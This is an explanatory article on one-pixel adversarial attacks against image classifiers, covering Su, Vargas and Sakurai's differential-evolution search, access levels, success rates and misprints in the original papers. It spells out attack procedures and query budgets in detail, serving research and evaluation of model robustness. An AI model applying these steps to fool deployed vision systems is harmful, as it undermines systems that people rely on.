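# Single-pixel adversarial attacks on image classifiers when the attacker can see output scores

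## What is a single-pixel attack, and what does the attacker see?

A single-pixel attack makes an image classifier give a different answer by changing the colour of one pixel. Most papers call it a one-pixel attack. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) made it well known. In that paper's version, the attacker can submit images to the classifier and read the score it returns for each class, but cannot look inside it.

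Slightly before Su and colleagues devoted their work to the single-pixel attack, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) asked in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* whether changing one pixel could force a mistake, and how strong the change would have to be. They then moved on to an attack that alters a few dozen pixels.

### From a grid of colours to an answer

A digital colour image is a grid of positions, each holding three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan call each number a coordinate and use "pixel" to mean all the coordinates at one location.

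Research on these attacks often uses two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 by 32 pixels and fall into ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Each picture has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 color values. ImageNet has a thousand classes and much larger photographs, which Su and colleagues resized to 227 by 227 (51,529 pixels) before attacking them. "One pixel" on ImageNet therefore means one pixel of the resized image that the network receives, not of the original photograph.

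A classifier is a function from that grid to a list of numbers, one per class. The raw numbers are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the answer. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale, so most networks finish with a step called softmax, which rescales them into positive numbers that sum to one. For classes 1 to n with logits z₁ to zₙ, the softmax probability of class k is

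pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose a toy classifier knows only cat, dog and ship, and gives a photograph of a cat the logits 4, 3 and 0. The exponentials are about 54.6, 20.1 and 1, which sum to 75.7, so the probabilities are about 0.72 for cat, 0.27 for dog and 0.01 for ship. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, but its output depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 14, 13 and 10 would give the same probabilities. Anyone who has the logits can compute the probabilities, but the probabilities determine the logits only up to an additive constant.

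The margin is the logit of the originally predicted class minus the highest logit among the others. In the example it is 4 − 3 = 1. The classifier's answer changes when the margin drops below zero, so the attacker tries to push it below zero. If recolouring one pixel shifts the logits to 3.2, 3.5 and 0, the margin falls to −0.3 and the attack succeeds, with dog now at a probability of 0.56 and cat at 0.42.

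### What counts as a successful attack

The altered photograph is an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, defines the term as an input designed to make a model err while still resembling a valid input to a human. In the review's formal definition, an adversarial example is an image x′ that lies within a small distance of the original x and gets a different predicted class. Most of the disagreement about what makes an attack mild or severe is about how to measure that distance.

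An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular wrong class chosen in advance, such as "ship" for a picture of a cat. Every targeted success is therefore also an untargeted success. In one of their main experiments, Su and colleagues used this by running nine targeted attacks on each CIFAR-10 image, one for each wrong class, and counting the image as open to untargeted attack if any of the nine worked.

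An untargeted attack can succeed by causing only a minor mistake. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that ImageNet has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, two wolf-like dogs, and that making a classifier confuse them is easy and fairly harmless. A targeted attack that makes it label a dog as an airplane is harder and more serious.

A query consists of submitting one image to the classifier and reading its output. The success rate is the share of attacked images whose predicted class changes as intended. This rate means little unless we know which images are in the denominator. For example, the follow-up paper *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) counts an attack as successful only if the classifier got the untouched image right, since an image it already misclassifies needs no attack.

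### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write x for the original image, and x′ for a copy that is identical except at one position (i, j), where the colour is now c. The attacker picks i, j and c. For a targeted attack on class t, the problem is to

maximise pₜ(x′) over all positions (i, j) and all colours c.

In an untargeted attack on an image of class y, the attacker tries to minimise p_y(x′), the classifier's score for class y on the altered image x′. The attacker can choose any position and colour for the one pixel, but must leave the rest of the image unchanged.

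Lowering p_y does not always change the classifier's answer. A class with a probability above one half is always the answer, so a pixel that lowers "cat" from 0.72 to 0.51 leaves the label unchanged. Below one half, the answer depends on how the rest of the probability is spread. At 0.42, "cat" would lose to a single class at 0.56 but beat two classes at 0.29 each. So after minimising the true class's probability on ImageNet, Su and colleagues still had to compare it with the highest probability among the other classes to decide whether the attack had succeeded.

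Their written version of the problem contains a slip that is worth knowing about, since anyone who goes back to the paper will meet it. They describe the attack as adding an array of changes e(x) to the image, subject to

‖e(x)‖₀ < d, with d = 1 for the one-pixel attack.

The symbol ‖·‖₀ counts nonzero entries. Read literally, the limit requires fewer than one changed entry, so the attacker may change nothing. The intended meaning is obviously "at most d". *QShield* (2026), a paper on defending networks with quantum circuits that still uses the attack as one of its tests, sensibly states the limit as d = 1 pixel changed.

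Replacing "<" with "≤" doesn't entirely fix the constraint, because Su and colleagues also assume that each entry of the array is one pixel. That holds for a greyscale image, but a colour pixel has three entries, so an attacker limited to one changed entry could adjust only the red value, for example. Their experiments let the attacker change all three, since each candidate in the search is a list of five numbers, two for the position and three for the colour. To match the experiments, the constraint should count changed positions rather than changed entries. Su and colleagues also describe a one-pixel change as a move along a line parallel to one axis of the space of images, but for a colour image it is a move within a three-dimensional slice of that space.

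The new colour must also be one that an image can contain. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan concede that their simplest attack, which strongly changes a randomly chosen pixel, can produce values outside the valid range. Wiyatno and colleagues recommend clipping each candidate to that range and rounding it to the same 8-bit steps as the original.

Under that condition, the number of candidate images is finite. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixel positions with 256³ possible colours at each, so there are about 17 billion candidates. At ImageNet's resized resolution there are about 865 billion. Testing each one takes a query, which makes trying them all impractical. Su and colleagues instead search with differential evolution, a method that keeps a population of candidates and improves it by mixing them.

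### One pixel does not mean invisible

Researchers usually measure the size of a change to an image in one of three ways. L0 counts the pixels changed. L2 is the straight-line length of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes. L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest individual change. According to *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), attacks commonly limit L2 or L∞ so that people cannot perceive the difference. Such an attack typically changes every pixel a little. The single-pixel attack limits L0 to one pixel but does not limit how much that pixel changes.

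These measures can differ greatly. For example, an attacker could change a CIFAR-10 image by shifting one pixel by 123 levels in each of its three colours, or by shifting every colour value in the image by 4 levels.

| Measure | One pixel, 123 levels per colour | Every number, 4 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 1 | 1,024 |
| Numbers changed | 3 | 3,072 |
| L2 length | about 213 | about 222 |
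| L∞ (largest change) | 123 | 4 |

The two changes have nearly the same L2 length, but the single-pixel change is thirty times larger by L∞ and a thousand times smaller by pixel count. Which attack is smaller therefore depends on the measure. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* calls the single-pixel version the opposite extreme to most earlier work, and warns that a network vulnerable to the usual attacks may resist this one, and vice versa.

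The figure of 123 is the average change per colour channel that Su and colleagues report for successful attacks on one of their CIFAR-10 networks. The averages were 133 and 145 for two others, and 158 for the ImageNet network. Each channel runs from 0 to 255, so these changes are roughly half the full range or more. That is about what one should expect, because the attack's objective doesn't favour small colour changes over large ones.

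How visible a one-pixel change is depends partly on the size of the image. One pixel is about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image, and when the image is displayed large enough for a person to make out the picture, a bright yellow dot on a dark horse is easy to spot. In a 227-by-227 photograph, one pixel covers 0.002% of the area, and Su and colleagues circled the altered pixels in red in their published examples so that readers could find them. They present the pixel limit as a practical way to keep changes hard to see, in contrast to an earlier attack that altered about 4% of the pixels and could leave obvious noise. *QShield* describes the change as "almost imperceptible", which seems too generous as a general statement. Wiyatno and colleagues distinguish "imperceptible" changes from "inconspicuous" ones, which a person may see without finding them suspicious. A stray dot that passes for a faulty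 sensor element would be inconspicuous.

### The ladder of access

The optimisation problem above assumes that the attacker can read pₜ or p_y, but not all systems allow this. The table lists the levels of access from most to least, with the names that different papers use for each.

| What the attacker can read | Usual names |
|---|---|
| Weights, architecture and gradients | white-box |
| Some of the internals, such as the architecture without the weights | gray-box |
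| Logits for every class | score-based or soft-label black-box |
| Probabilities for every class | the same, or plain "black-box"; also "semi black-box" |
| Scores for the top few classes, or only the top one | partial-information |
| Labels without scores | label-only, decision-based or hard-label |
| No output from the target | transfer attack |

An attacker with the most access can compute gradients, which show whether to raise or lower each number in the image to increase the classifier's error most. With the least access, the attacker builds adversarial examples against another network and hopes they also fool the target, which they often do.

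The terms for the levels of access in between are inconsistent. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has tried to standardize them in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which divides black-box attacks into score-based ones, where the attacker gets confidence scores or logits, and decision-based ones, where the attacker gets only the final label. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) makes the same distinction using the terms "soft-label" and "hard-label", and calls the hard-label setting more realistic and more challenging. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) treats access to complete scores as the normal case and calls attacks with anything less "restricted" black-box attacks.

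*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of each middle level from real products of the time. Clarifai's detector for unsafe images returned a probability. Google Cloud Vision returned "confidence" scores for up to ten classes, and these did not sum to one. Google Photos labeled a user's pictures without giving any scores. The partial-information level includes the case where the attacker sees only the winning class and its score. This makes a targeted attack difficult, because the attacker can't see the target class's score unless that class is winning.

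Published attacks don't always do better when the attacker sees more of the output. In *SoK*, a survey of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) built what they describe as the best attack so far for the setting where the attacker sees only the top few scores, and it still did worse than attacks that use the label alone. In principle, seeing scores can't put an attacker at a disadvantage, since the attacker could always ignore them. The gap reflects where researchers have put their effort.

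Su and colleagues call their attack "semi black-box", meaning that it needs the probabilities but no gradients or knowledge of the network's structure. (Their abstract calls it "a black-box attack".) It therefore belongs on the probabilities row. An attacker who gets logits instead can do at least as much, so it makes sense to use "semi black-box" for both.

In a footnote, Wiyatno and colleagues call the term "semi-black-box" questionable because only some black-box models return prediction probabilities in practice. They are right about the practice, as Google Photos shows, but it is less clear that this counts against the term. An attack that requires probabilities needs a name that warns readers of the requirement, and "semi" at least does that. Plain "black-box" is worse in this respect, because Ilyas and colleagues use it for an attacker who receives every class probability, while to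 most people it would suggest a system that reveals only its answer.

A better objection to the term "semi black-box" is that it suggests the attacker has some knowledge of the model's internals. NIST calls that a gray-box attacker, who may know the architecture or the features the model uses. A semi black-box attacker knows none of this. Their only advantage is the extra information the system returns with each answer, which the operator can withhold without changing the network.

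## How is the right pixel found?

An attacker can test only a tiny fraction of the 17 billion or so one-pixel changes to a CIFAR-10 image, so must choose which ones. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan began with the crudest method, picking a pixel at random, changing it strongly and checking whether the classifier's answer changed. Su and colleagues replaced the random picks with a search that uses the scores from earlier tests to choose which changes to test next.

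### Random trials

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan call a pixel critical if changing it, and nothing else, makes the network misclassify the image. Settling whether a given pixel is critical could mean trying all 16.8 million colours there. In their experiments they tried one colour per pixel. Before an image reaches the network, a normalisation step shifts and rescales its colour values, so that some become negative and others positive. The test then replaces each of the pixel's three values v with

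p × sign(v)

where p is a number the attacker sets, the perturbation parameter. With p = 5, a pixel with normalised values (0.8, −0.3, 1.1) becomes (5, −5, 5). The rule keeps the sign of each value and ignores everything else about the image and the network.

The procedure draws pixels at random, making half as many draws as the image has pixels. For CIFAR-10 that means 512 draws, which land on about 400 different positions because some repeat. The share of draws that change the classifier's answer is an estimate of the share of critical pixels. The attacker needs to see only the winning class for this, since each test checks only whether that class changes.

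They ran it on 1,000 random test images from each of four datasets, with p set to 1, 5, 10 and 100, and counted only images that the network had classified correctly. The larger p was, the more pixels were critical. On CIFAR-10 with p = 100, almost 80% of the sampled pixels were critical on average. CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) had more critical pixels than MNIST (handwritten digits) and STL10 (photographs of 96 by 96 pixels). Their explanation is that most of an MNIST image is empty background, and that one pixel matters less in a larger picture like those in STL10. Both ideas are plausible, but the datasets also differ in many other ways.

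The 80% figure overstates the practical threat. Under the usual normalisation, real colours fall within two or three units of zero, so p = 100 is dozens of times brighter than white, and no image file can hold it. The cases at p = 1 are closer to a real attack. They include an automobile classified as a truck and a cat classified as a dog.

The ImageNet experiments changed random sets of 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, instead of single pixels. They used a larger p and up to 5,000 trials per image. As before, stronger changes made critical sets more common.

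The 2016 paper measured the single-pixel attack systematically and produced quantitative results, though with colours that are sometimes impossible. Su and colleagues unfairly write that this earlier work did neither, possibly because they cite a later version. That version, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's 2017 *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, kept the multi-pixel attack but dropped the single-pixel trials.

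### From one pixel to a few dozen

The multi-pixel attack is meant to avoid impossible colours, which are pixel values outside the image's valid range. If the attacker chooses the pixels carefully, smaller changes are enough, and the values can stay within that range. The attacker needs more than the predicted label to choose them, so this attack uses the probability the classifier gives the true class.

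The attacker searches in rounds. In the first round, the attacker picks a random 10% of the pixel positions and makes one test copy of the image for each, with that pixel set to ±p, to find which pixels lower the true class's probability most. The attacker then discards the copies and permanently changes the five most effective pixels in the image, this time more gently, by multiplying each colour value by 1.5. If the classifier still labels the image correctly, the next round tests the pixels in a small square around each of those five. The attack stops after 150 rounds, so it can change at most 750 pixels.

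A value that leaves the valid range wraps round to the other end, so the "gentle" rule turns some very bright pixels dark. If the range is −2 to 2, for example, a value of 1.0 becomes 1.5, but a value of 1.8 becomes 2.7, which wraps to −1.3.

The pseudocode sorts the test copies in the wrong order. It ranks them by the true class's probability, highest first, and takes the top five, which contain the least useful pixels. The accompanying text makes the intended order clear.

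The table gives results for one network per dataset. The first four rows use the Network-in-Network architecture, and the ImageNet row uses a VGG network. The fourth column can be calculated from the two error rates, assuming that images the network already got wrong stay wrong.

| Dataset | Error before | Error after | Correctly classified images flipped | Average pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
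| CIFAR-10 | 11.65% | 97.63% | 97% | 38 of 1,024 |
| SVHN | 9.71% | 97.06% | 97% | 46 of 1,024 |
| MNIST | 0.33% | 91.42% | 91% | 18 of 784 |
| STL10 | 29.81% | 58.17% | 40% | 111 of 9,216 |
| ImageNet | 58.27% | 93.59% | 85% | 216 of 50,176 |

MNIST had few critical pixels in the random trials, yet changing about 18 well-chosen pixels caused most of its images to be misclassified. STL10 remained hard to attack. The 2017 version adds a targeted attack, which maximises the probability of a chosen class instead. On CIFAR-10, this attack caused 71% of images from other classes to be classified as "airplane", but only 21% as "frog".

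Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan argue that their search approximates the network's gradient without access to it, because each test copy shows how the score reacts to one pixel. They checked this on ImageNet against saliency maps, which rank pixels by how strongly a small change affects the true class's probability. Computing these maps requires full access to the network. More than 23% of the pixels the attack chose were in the map's top tenth, compared with the 10% expected from random choice. But about three quarters of the chosen pixels were outside the top tenth, so the match with the gradient is loose.

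This method searches hard for the right positions but barely searches for colours, since a fixed rule sets them. That is fine when the attacker can change forty pixels, but an attacker who can change only one must also choose its colour well.

### Differential evolution, step by step

Su and colleagues search for the pixel's position and colour together, using a general-purpose method for minimising functions from *Differential Evolution* (Storn and Price, 1997). The method needs only the function's values at chosen points, not its formula or gradient, so an attacker who sees only output scores can use it.

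Each candidate is a position and a colour, written (x, y, R, G, B). To score a candidate, the attacker sets that pixel in a copy of the image to that colour, submits the copy to the classifier and reads the relevant probability.

1. Create 400 random candidates. On CIFAR-10, x and y are uniform between 1 and 32. Each colour value comes from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127.
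2. For each of the 400 places in the population, pick three candidates at random and combine them into a new one, the child.
3. Score each child and compare it with the candidate that already holds its place, which Su and colleagues call its parent. The better of the two keeps the place.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 100 generations, or stop early if a candidate is good enough.

The search maximises the probability of the target class in the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and minimises the probability of the true class on ImageNet. The sequel, *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, reuses the same settings with the ImageNet objective.

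The early-stopping rules differ too. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, a targeted search stops once the target class passes 50%, which guarantees that it ranks first. The ImageNet search stops once the true class falls below 5%. This threshold is odd because, with a thousand classes, the true class could sit at 4% and still rank first. More often, the search will continue after the attack has already succeeded, for example when the true class has dropped to 30% and another class has reached 35%. Checking which class ranks first after every test would avoid both problems without extra queries.

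The starting colours are drawn with a standard deviation of 127, so about 32% of the values fall below 0 or above 255, and roughly two thirds of the starting candidates contain at least one invalid value. Su and colleagues give no rule for handling these values in their description of the settings. The obvious fix is to clip them to the nearest valid value, in which case about one channel in six starts at 0 and another one in six at 255. The search would then begin with many saturated colours, which probably helps because the attack doesn't limit how much a pixel's colour can change.

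### One update, worked through

The rule for making a child is

child = a + F × (b − c)

where a, b and c are the three randomly picked candidates and F is the scale factor, which Su and colleagues set to 0.5. Suppose the three are

a = (10, 12, 200, 40, 30)
b = (14, 8, 250, 10, 90)
c = (6, 16, 150, 50, 10)

The difference b − c is (8, −8, 100, −40, 80). Half of it is (4, −4, 50, −20, 40), and adding that to a gives

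child = (14, 8, 250, 20, 70)

The child is a pixel four columns and four rows away from a, with more red and blue and less green. It shares b's position and red value only by coincidence. Half of an odd difference isn't a whole number, so an implementation has to round positions and colours before it can paint the pixel.

The child replaces the current candidate in its place only if it lowers the true class's score further. Suppose the child belongs to place 57, where the current candidate lowers that score to 0.61. If the child lowers it to 0.48, it takes over. If it only reaches 0.62, the attacker discards it, even if it would have beaten 300 of the other candidates. This rule discards some good candidates, but it stops one early success from filling the whole population with near-copies of itself.

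Storn and Price based each step on the differences between candidates in the population so that users wouldn't have to set step sizes by hand. At the start, the candidates are scattered over the whole image, so the differences are large and the search makes big jumps. As the surviving candidates gather in a promising area, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. Each number changes by an amount that suits its own current spread, so the same method works for both positions, which span 32 values, and colours, which span 256.

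A reader who takes the formula from Su and colleagues will get something else, because they print it with a plus sign:

child = a + F × (b + c)

With the same three candidates, b + c is (20, 24, 400, 60, 100). Half of that is (10, 12, 200, 30, 50), and the child is (20, 24, 400, 70, 80). Its red value of 400 is far outside the range.

With F = 0.5, the plus sign makes the average child twice the population average. Positions with a mean of 16.5 produce children with a mean of 33, just outside a 32-pixel image, and the mean colour value goes from 128 to 256. The search would keep drifting towards the bottom-right corner and towards white. With the minus sign, the children have the same mean as the population.

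The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint. Su and colleagues present the formula as the usual one, and Storn and Price define the method as adding a weighted difference. The following year, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018) printed the same plus sign in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, but described the term as the difference between two candidates.

### Leaving out crossover

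The original method has one more step, called crossover, between making the child and scoring it. Crossover replaces some of the child's numbers with those of the parent it will be compared with. Su and colleagues leave this step out, so the "parent" contributes nothing to its child unless it is one of the three picked candidates.

In their 2018 paper, they tested whether this matters, using an attack that changes five pixels and also penalises strong colour changes. They let the child inherit the parent's positions, colours, both or neither, with various probabilities, and attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images with each version. The success rates ranged from 70.9% to 72.3%. With 500 images, such a rate varies by about two percentage points by chance alone, so they found no effect of crossover.

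Su and colleagues go further and suggest that a pixel's position and colour belong together, so that a colour that works in one place is useless in another. The results are weak evidence for this, though it may be true. If mixing positions and colours ruined good candidates, the versions that mixed them most should have done worse, and they didn't. One result points towards a simpler reading, that the search had more tests than it needed. In the most extreme version, the child took its parent's positions nine times in ten and its parent's colours nine times in ten. If the two steps were independent, about 81% of the children were exact copies of their parents and testing them gave the attacker no new information, yet the success rate was still 72.1%.

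### 40,000 tests, 17 billion candidates

A full run of 100 generations with 400 children each takes 40,000 evaluations, plus 400 for the starting population. For a CIFAR-10 image, that covers at most about one in 430,000 possible candidates. Su and colleagues kept the same budget for ImageNet, where it covers about one in 22 million.

Those ratios make the attack look miraculous, and they're misleading. What matters is how many of the 17 billion candidates would succeed. If a share q of them would, then n random tests find at least one with probability

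1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If an image has only one vulnerable position, and half of all colours there change the classifier's answer, then a random test succeeds with probability q = 1/2,048, and 40,000 such tests would succeed about 20 times. Even if only 2.6% of colours worked at that position, 40,000 random tests would have a 63% chance of finding one.

The search space is huge mainly because there are so many colours, but similar colours mostly have similar effects, so an attacker doesn't need to test red values of 200, 201 and 202 separately. The budget allows 39 tests at each position of a CIFAR-10 image, which is enough to try every combination of three levels of red, green and blue (27 colours).

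The search needs guidance much more on ImageNet, where the resized image has 51,529 positions, too many for 40,000 tests to cover. In the same example of one vulnerable position with half of its colours working, random testing would succeed only about 32% of the time.

The output scores guide the search. If changing a pixel lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.95 to 0.60, the search can keep that change and build on it, even though the predicted label is still "cat". With labels alone, the change would look the same as one that had no effect. Building on a candidate only helps if good candidates tend to have better ones nearby. That is a reasonable assumption for colours but less obviously true for positions, since changing one pixel might affect the network's output while changing its neighbour does not.

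In their 2018 paper, Su and colleagues varied the scale factor F in the five-pixel attack, which controls how far a child is from its starting point. The success rate was 70.6% with F = 0.1 and 72.0% with F = 0.9. They infer that vulnerable pixels are grouped together, so that small steps from a good pixel find other good ones. The result fits that idea, but it would also fit there being so many solutions that any reasonable search finds one, and the crossover results give some support to this second explanation. The average colour change rose from about 20 levels per channel at F = 0.1 to about 26 at F = 0.9.

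In the most direct check for the one-pixel attack itself, Su and colleagues compared differential evolution with random guessing on an equal budget. Differential evolution found more successful pixels on all three networks, by a margin that varied a lot between them.

### When the search stalls

The search creates new positions only from the differences between existing ones. If a, b and c are all at (14, 8), the child is at (14, 8) too, whatever F is. Once the whole population has gathered on one pixel, the search can only adjust that pixel's colour. If no colour works there, the attack fails, even if there is a vulnerable pixel elsewhere in the image. Many other evolutionary methods add random changes in each generation, so they can still reach other pixels. This search instead relies on a large population and the rule that each child can replace only one candidate, which together slow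 the gathering.

A lone vulnerable pixel is also hard to find because the search starts with only 400 candidates, which cover about a third of the positions in a CIFAR-10 image but less than 1% of those in a resized ImageNet picture. If the pixel's neighbours have no effect on the score, the search has nothing to guide it towards the pixel and can find it only by chance.

Flat scores also make the search harder. If nearly every candidate leaves the true class's score close to 1, the choice between child and parent depends on tiny differences that may mean little. Differential evolution can still work on some functions with plateaus. Storn and Price tested it on a staircase-shaped function of five variables, which it solved in about 850 evaluations on average, compared with some 90,000 for one rival method. But each step of that staircase leads down towards the solution, and they had tuned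 the settings for each test problem separately. There is no guarantee that an image classifier's plateaus lead towards a solution, and Su and colleagues used their CIFAR-10 settings on ImageNet without retuning them.

Su and colleagues plotted how the true class's probability fell over 100 generations, for 30 CIFAR-10 images per network and 15 ImageNet images. In some runs it fell smoothly, as expected if the search was gradually improving a good pixel. In others it dropped abruptly between two generations, perhaps because a child had found a much better pixel. The drops were smaller on ImageNet. Su and colleagues take the steady decline of the average as a sign that the evolution works as expected, but the average could hardly have risen, since a child replaces its parent only if it scores better. All the plotted runs were successful attacks, so they don't show what a stalled search looks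 like.

A failed search doesn't prove that an image is safe, because it leaves almost all of the 17 billion candidates untested. Su and colleagues expect that more generations or a larger population would raise their success rates. But to save time in the targeted attacks on the original CIFAR-10 test set, they cut the population to 300 and the limit to 50 generations, which allows 15,000 evaluations per target class instead of 40,000. The full search might have succeeded on some of the images where this shorter one failed.

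## How often does changing one pixel work?

On ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs, Su and colleagues changed the classifier's answer for 23% to 35% of images, depending on the network. The better-known figure of around 70% comes from a different collection of CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, they succeeded on 16% of images. In a 2025 test on more accurate ImageNet networks, the success rate was mostly 2% to 4%, but that test may have used a much smaller search.

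### The original experiments

| Images | Network | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle CIFAR-10 | AllConv | 19.82% | 68.71% |
| Kaggle CIFAR-10 | Network in Network | 23.15% | 72.85% |
| Kaggle CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 17.09% | 63.53% |
| Original CIFAR-10 test set | AllConv | 3.56% | 22.60% |
| Original CIFAR-10 test set | Network in Network | 4.93% | 35.20% |
| Original CIFAR-10 test set | VGG16 | 6.00% | 31.40% |
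| ImageNet | AlexNet | not tested | 16.04% |

All four are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each untargeted rate on CIFAR-10 is a percentage of 500 images, and the ImageNet rate is a percentage of 150 images. The targeted rates are percentages of all attempts, with nine attempts per image.

On the original test set, targeted attacks succeeded about one time in twenty. A vulnerable image could usually be misclassified as only one or two wrong classes. For AllConv, the percentages correspond to 96 successes in 2,700 targeted attempts, on 68 of the 300 images used for that test.

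Success depends heavily on which class the attacker is aiming for. Changing one pixel made classifiers mistake cats for dogs far more easily than for automobiles. On the original test set, ships were often misclassified as airplanes, but the reverse was rare. But Su and colleagues also show a picture of a dog that could be moved into any of the nine other classes by changing one pixel.

The ImageNet result is less precise because the sample is small. With about 24 successes in 150 images, the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 23%. The 16% must count only answers that the pixel changed, because AlexNet's stated accuracy is 57.26%, and counting its existing errors as successes would have put the rate at about 43% before any attack. Su and colleagues warn that preparing the photographs differently, for example by cropping instead of resizing, could change the result.

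### Why the Kaggle images were easier

Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, has its own CIFAR-10 test set of 300,000 images. Su and colleagues found that some were rotated, clipped or blurred, and some had a few random bad pixels. The procedure that produced these changes is not public.

The two experiments also counted success differently. On the Kaggle images, Su and colleagues attacked every image in their sample, including those the network had misclassified, and counted an attack as successful if it changed the network's prediction. On the original test set, they attacked only correctly classified images.

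Misclassified images can't explain most of the gap, even though they should be easy to flip because the network is often unsure about them. At its stated accuracy of 86.94%, AllConv would misclassify about 13% of the Kaggle images. If the attack flipped all of those, and flipped the rest at the original test set's rate of 22.6%, the total would be about 33%, less than half of the reported 68.71%. The same calculation gives 43% for Network in Network and 41% for VGG16. To reach 68.71% in this way, AllConv would have to misclassify about 60% of the Kaggle images.

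Running more tests per image doesn't seem to explain the gap either. The untargeted rates on the Kaggle images come from the nine targeted searches per image, each with up to 40,000 tests. On the original test set, Su and colleagues got the rates in the table from one search per image that tried to lower the true class's probability. They also ran nine shorter targeted searches per image, with up to 135,000 tests in total, which gave untargeted rates of 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%. Chance could account for the differences between the two sets of rates, so more than tripling the number of tests had no visible effect.

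That leaves the modified images as the most likely cause. Blur and stray pixels can make a network less confident, so a smaller change to the image is enough to alter its classification. Su and colleagues give much the same explanation, citing the networks' higher accuracy and confidence on the original test set. They also made slight changes to two of the networks between the experiments, removing a pooling layer from Network in Network and a normalisation step from AllConv, and these changes may have contributed.

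So 23% to 35% is the better estimate for clean photographs. The Kaggle rates come from a mixture of clean and degraded ones, which may be closer to what real cameras produce. But without knowing how Kaggle altered the images, it's hard to say which cameras or conditions the rates represent.

VGG16 was the hardest of the three networks to fool on the Kaggle images, while AllConv was the hardest on the original test set. A comparison of architectures on one set of images therefore may not hold for another.

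The Kaggle percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of images. For example, 68.71% of 500 images is 343.55. The ImageNet rate has the same problem, since 24 successes in 150 would be 16.00%, not 16.04%. Perhaps the samples weren't exactly the stated size. The untargeted rates on the original test set do give whole numbers (113, 176 and 157 images out of 500).

### Where the 70.97% figure comes from

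Some surveys give the attack's success rate as 70.97%. That number is the average of the untargeted rates (73.80%, 73.04% and 66.08%) that Su and colleagues reported for the three CIFAR-10 networks in a November 2017 version of the paper. The abstract of the final version gives 68.36%, the average of the three Kaggle rates in the table.

In the 2017 version, Su and colleagues say the images came from the CIFAR-10 test set. But the rates they report are close to the later Kaggle results and far from those on the original test set, so the images probably came from Kaggle too. Quoting 70.97% as the rate for ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs likely overstates it by a factor of two or three.

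The average confidence of the fooled networks also fell between the versions, from 97.47% to 73.22%, mostly because the searches stopped at a lower threshold. In 2017, each search continued until the target class reached 99%, whereas the final version's searches stopped at 50%. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the networks had become harder to fool.

According to a caption in the final paper, one pixel is enough to create adversarial images from "most of the natural images", but the rates beside the caption are 35.20% and 31.40%. The caption is left over from the 2017 version, where the rates were 73.04% and 66.08%.

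### What random guessing finds

Su and colleagues ran their comparison with random guessing on the Kaggle images, giving a random pixel a random colour each time.

| Network | Differential evolution | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.71% | 49.70% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% |

The paper concludes that vulnerable pixels are quite common on the first two networks and less common on VGG16. That estimate depends on the number of random guesses, which the paper reports inconsistently. It describes 100 random changes per image, but later says that random guessing and differential evolution each had 80,000 evaluations.

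The two numbers imply very different success rates for one-pixel changes. If random guessing needs 100 guesses to have an even chance of making AllConv misclassify an image, about 0.7% of all possible one-pixel changes to that image must work. That is some 120 million of the 17 billion possible changes, or as many as there would be if any colour worked at seven of the 1,024 positions. If it needs 80,000 guesses, only about one change in 115,000 works, and the total is less than 1% of the number of colours possible at a single position.

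The first account is more believable. Su and colleagues mention the 100 attempts twice and define the random attack's confidence as the highest value among them. The figure of 80,000 also doesn't match their differential evolution settings, which allow 40,000 tests per search, and "quite common" would be a strange description of one candidate in 115,000.

But if random guessing had only 100 tests, the comparison is weak evidence for the value of a guided search, because differential evolution had up to 360,000 tests per image. Some of its advantage, perhaps most of it, would come from trying more pixels. Even so, an attacker guessing at random could fool AllConv on half of the Kaggle images.

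### A default search of 110 tests

Researchers who use the attack as one test among many often run it from a software library, so the library's default settings can determine the success rate. By default, Torchattacks, an open-source collection of attacks, runs its one-pixel search for 10 steps with a population of 10.

The population setting passes through two calculations. First, the code divides it by the number of values in a candidate. A colour pixel has five, so 10 becomes 2. The search routine then multiplies this by five again, which gives 10 candidates. DeepRobust, another library that adapts the same open-source code, documents the maximum number of tests as

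(steps + 1) × multiplier × values per candidate = 11 × 2 × 5 = 110

The extra step is scoring the starting population. For a greyscale image, a candidate has only three values, and rounding lowers the maximum to 99 queries. Torchattacks also checks after each generation whether the best candidate has changed the classifier's answer, which can add another ten queries.

The full search by Su and colleagues allows 40,400 tests, nearly 370 times as many as the Torchattacks default. A Torchattacks user who wants a similar number of tests has to set the population to 400 and the steps to 100.

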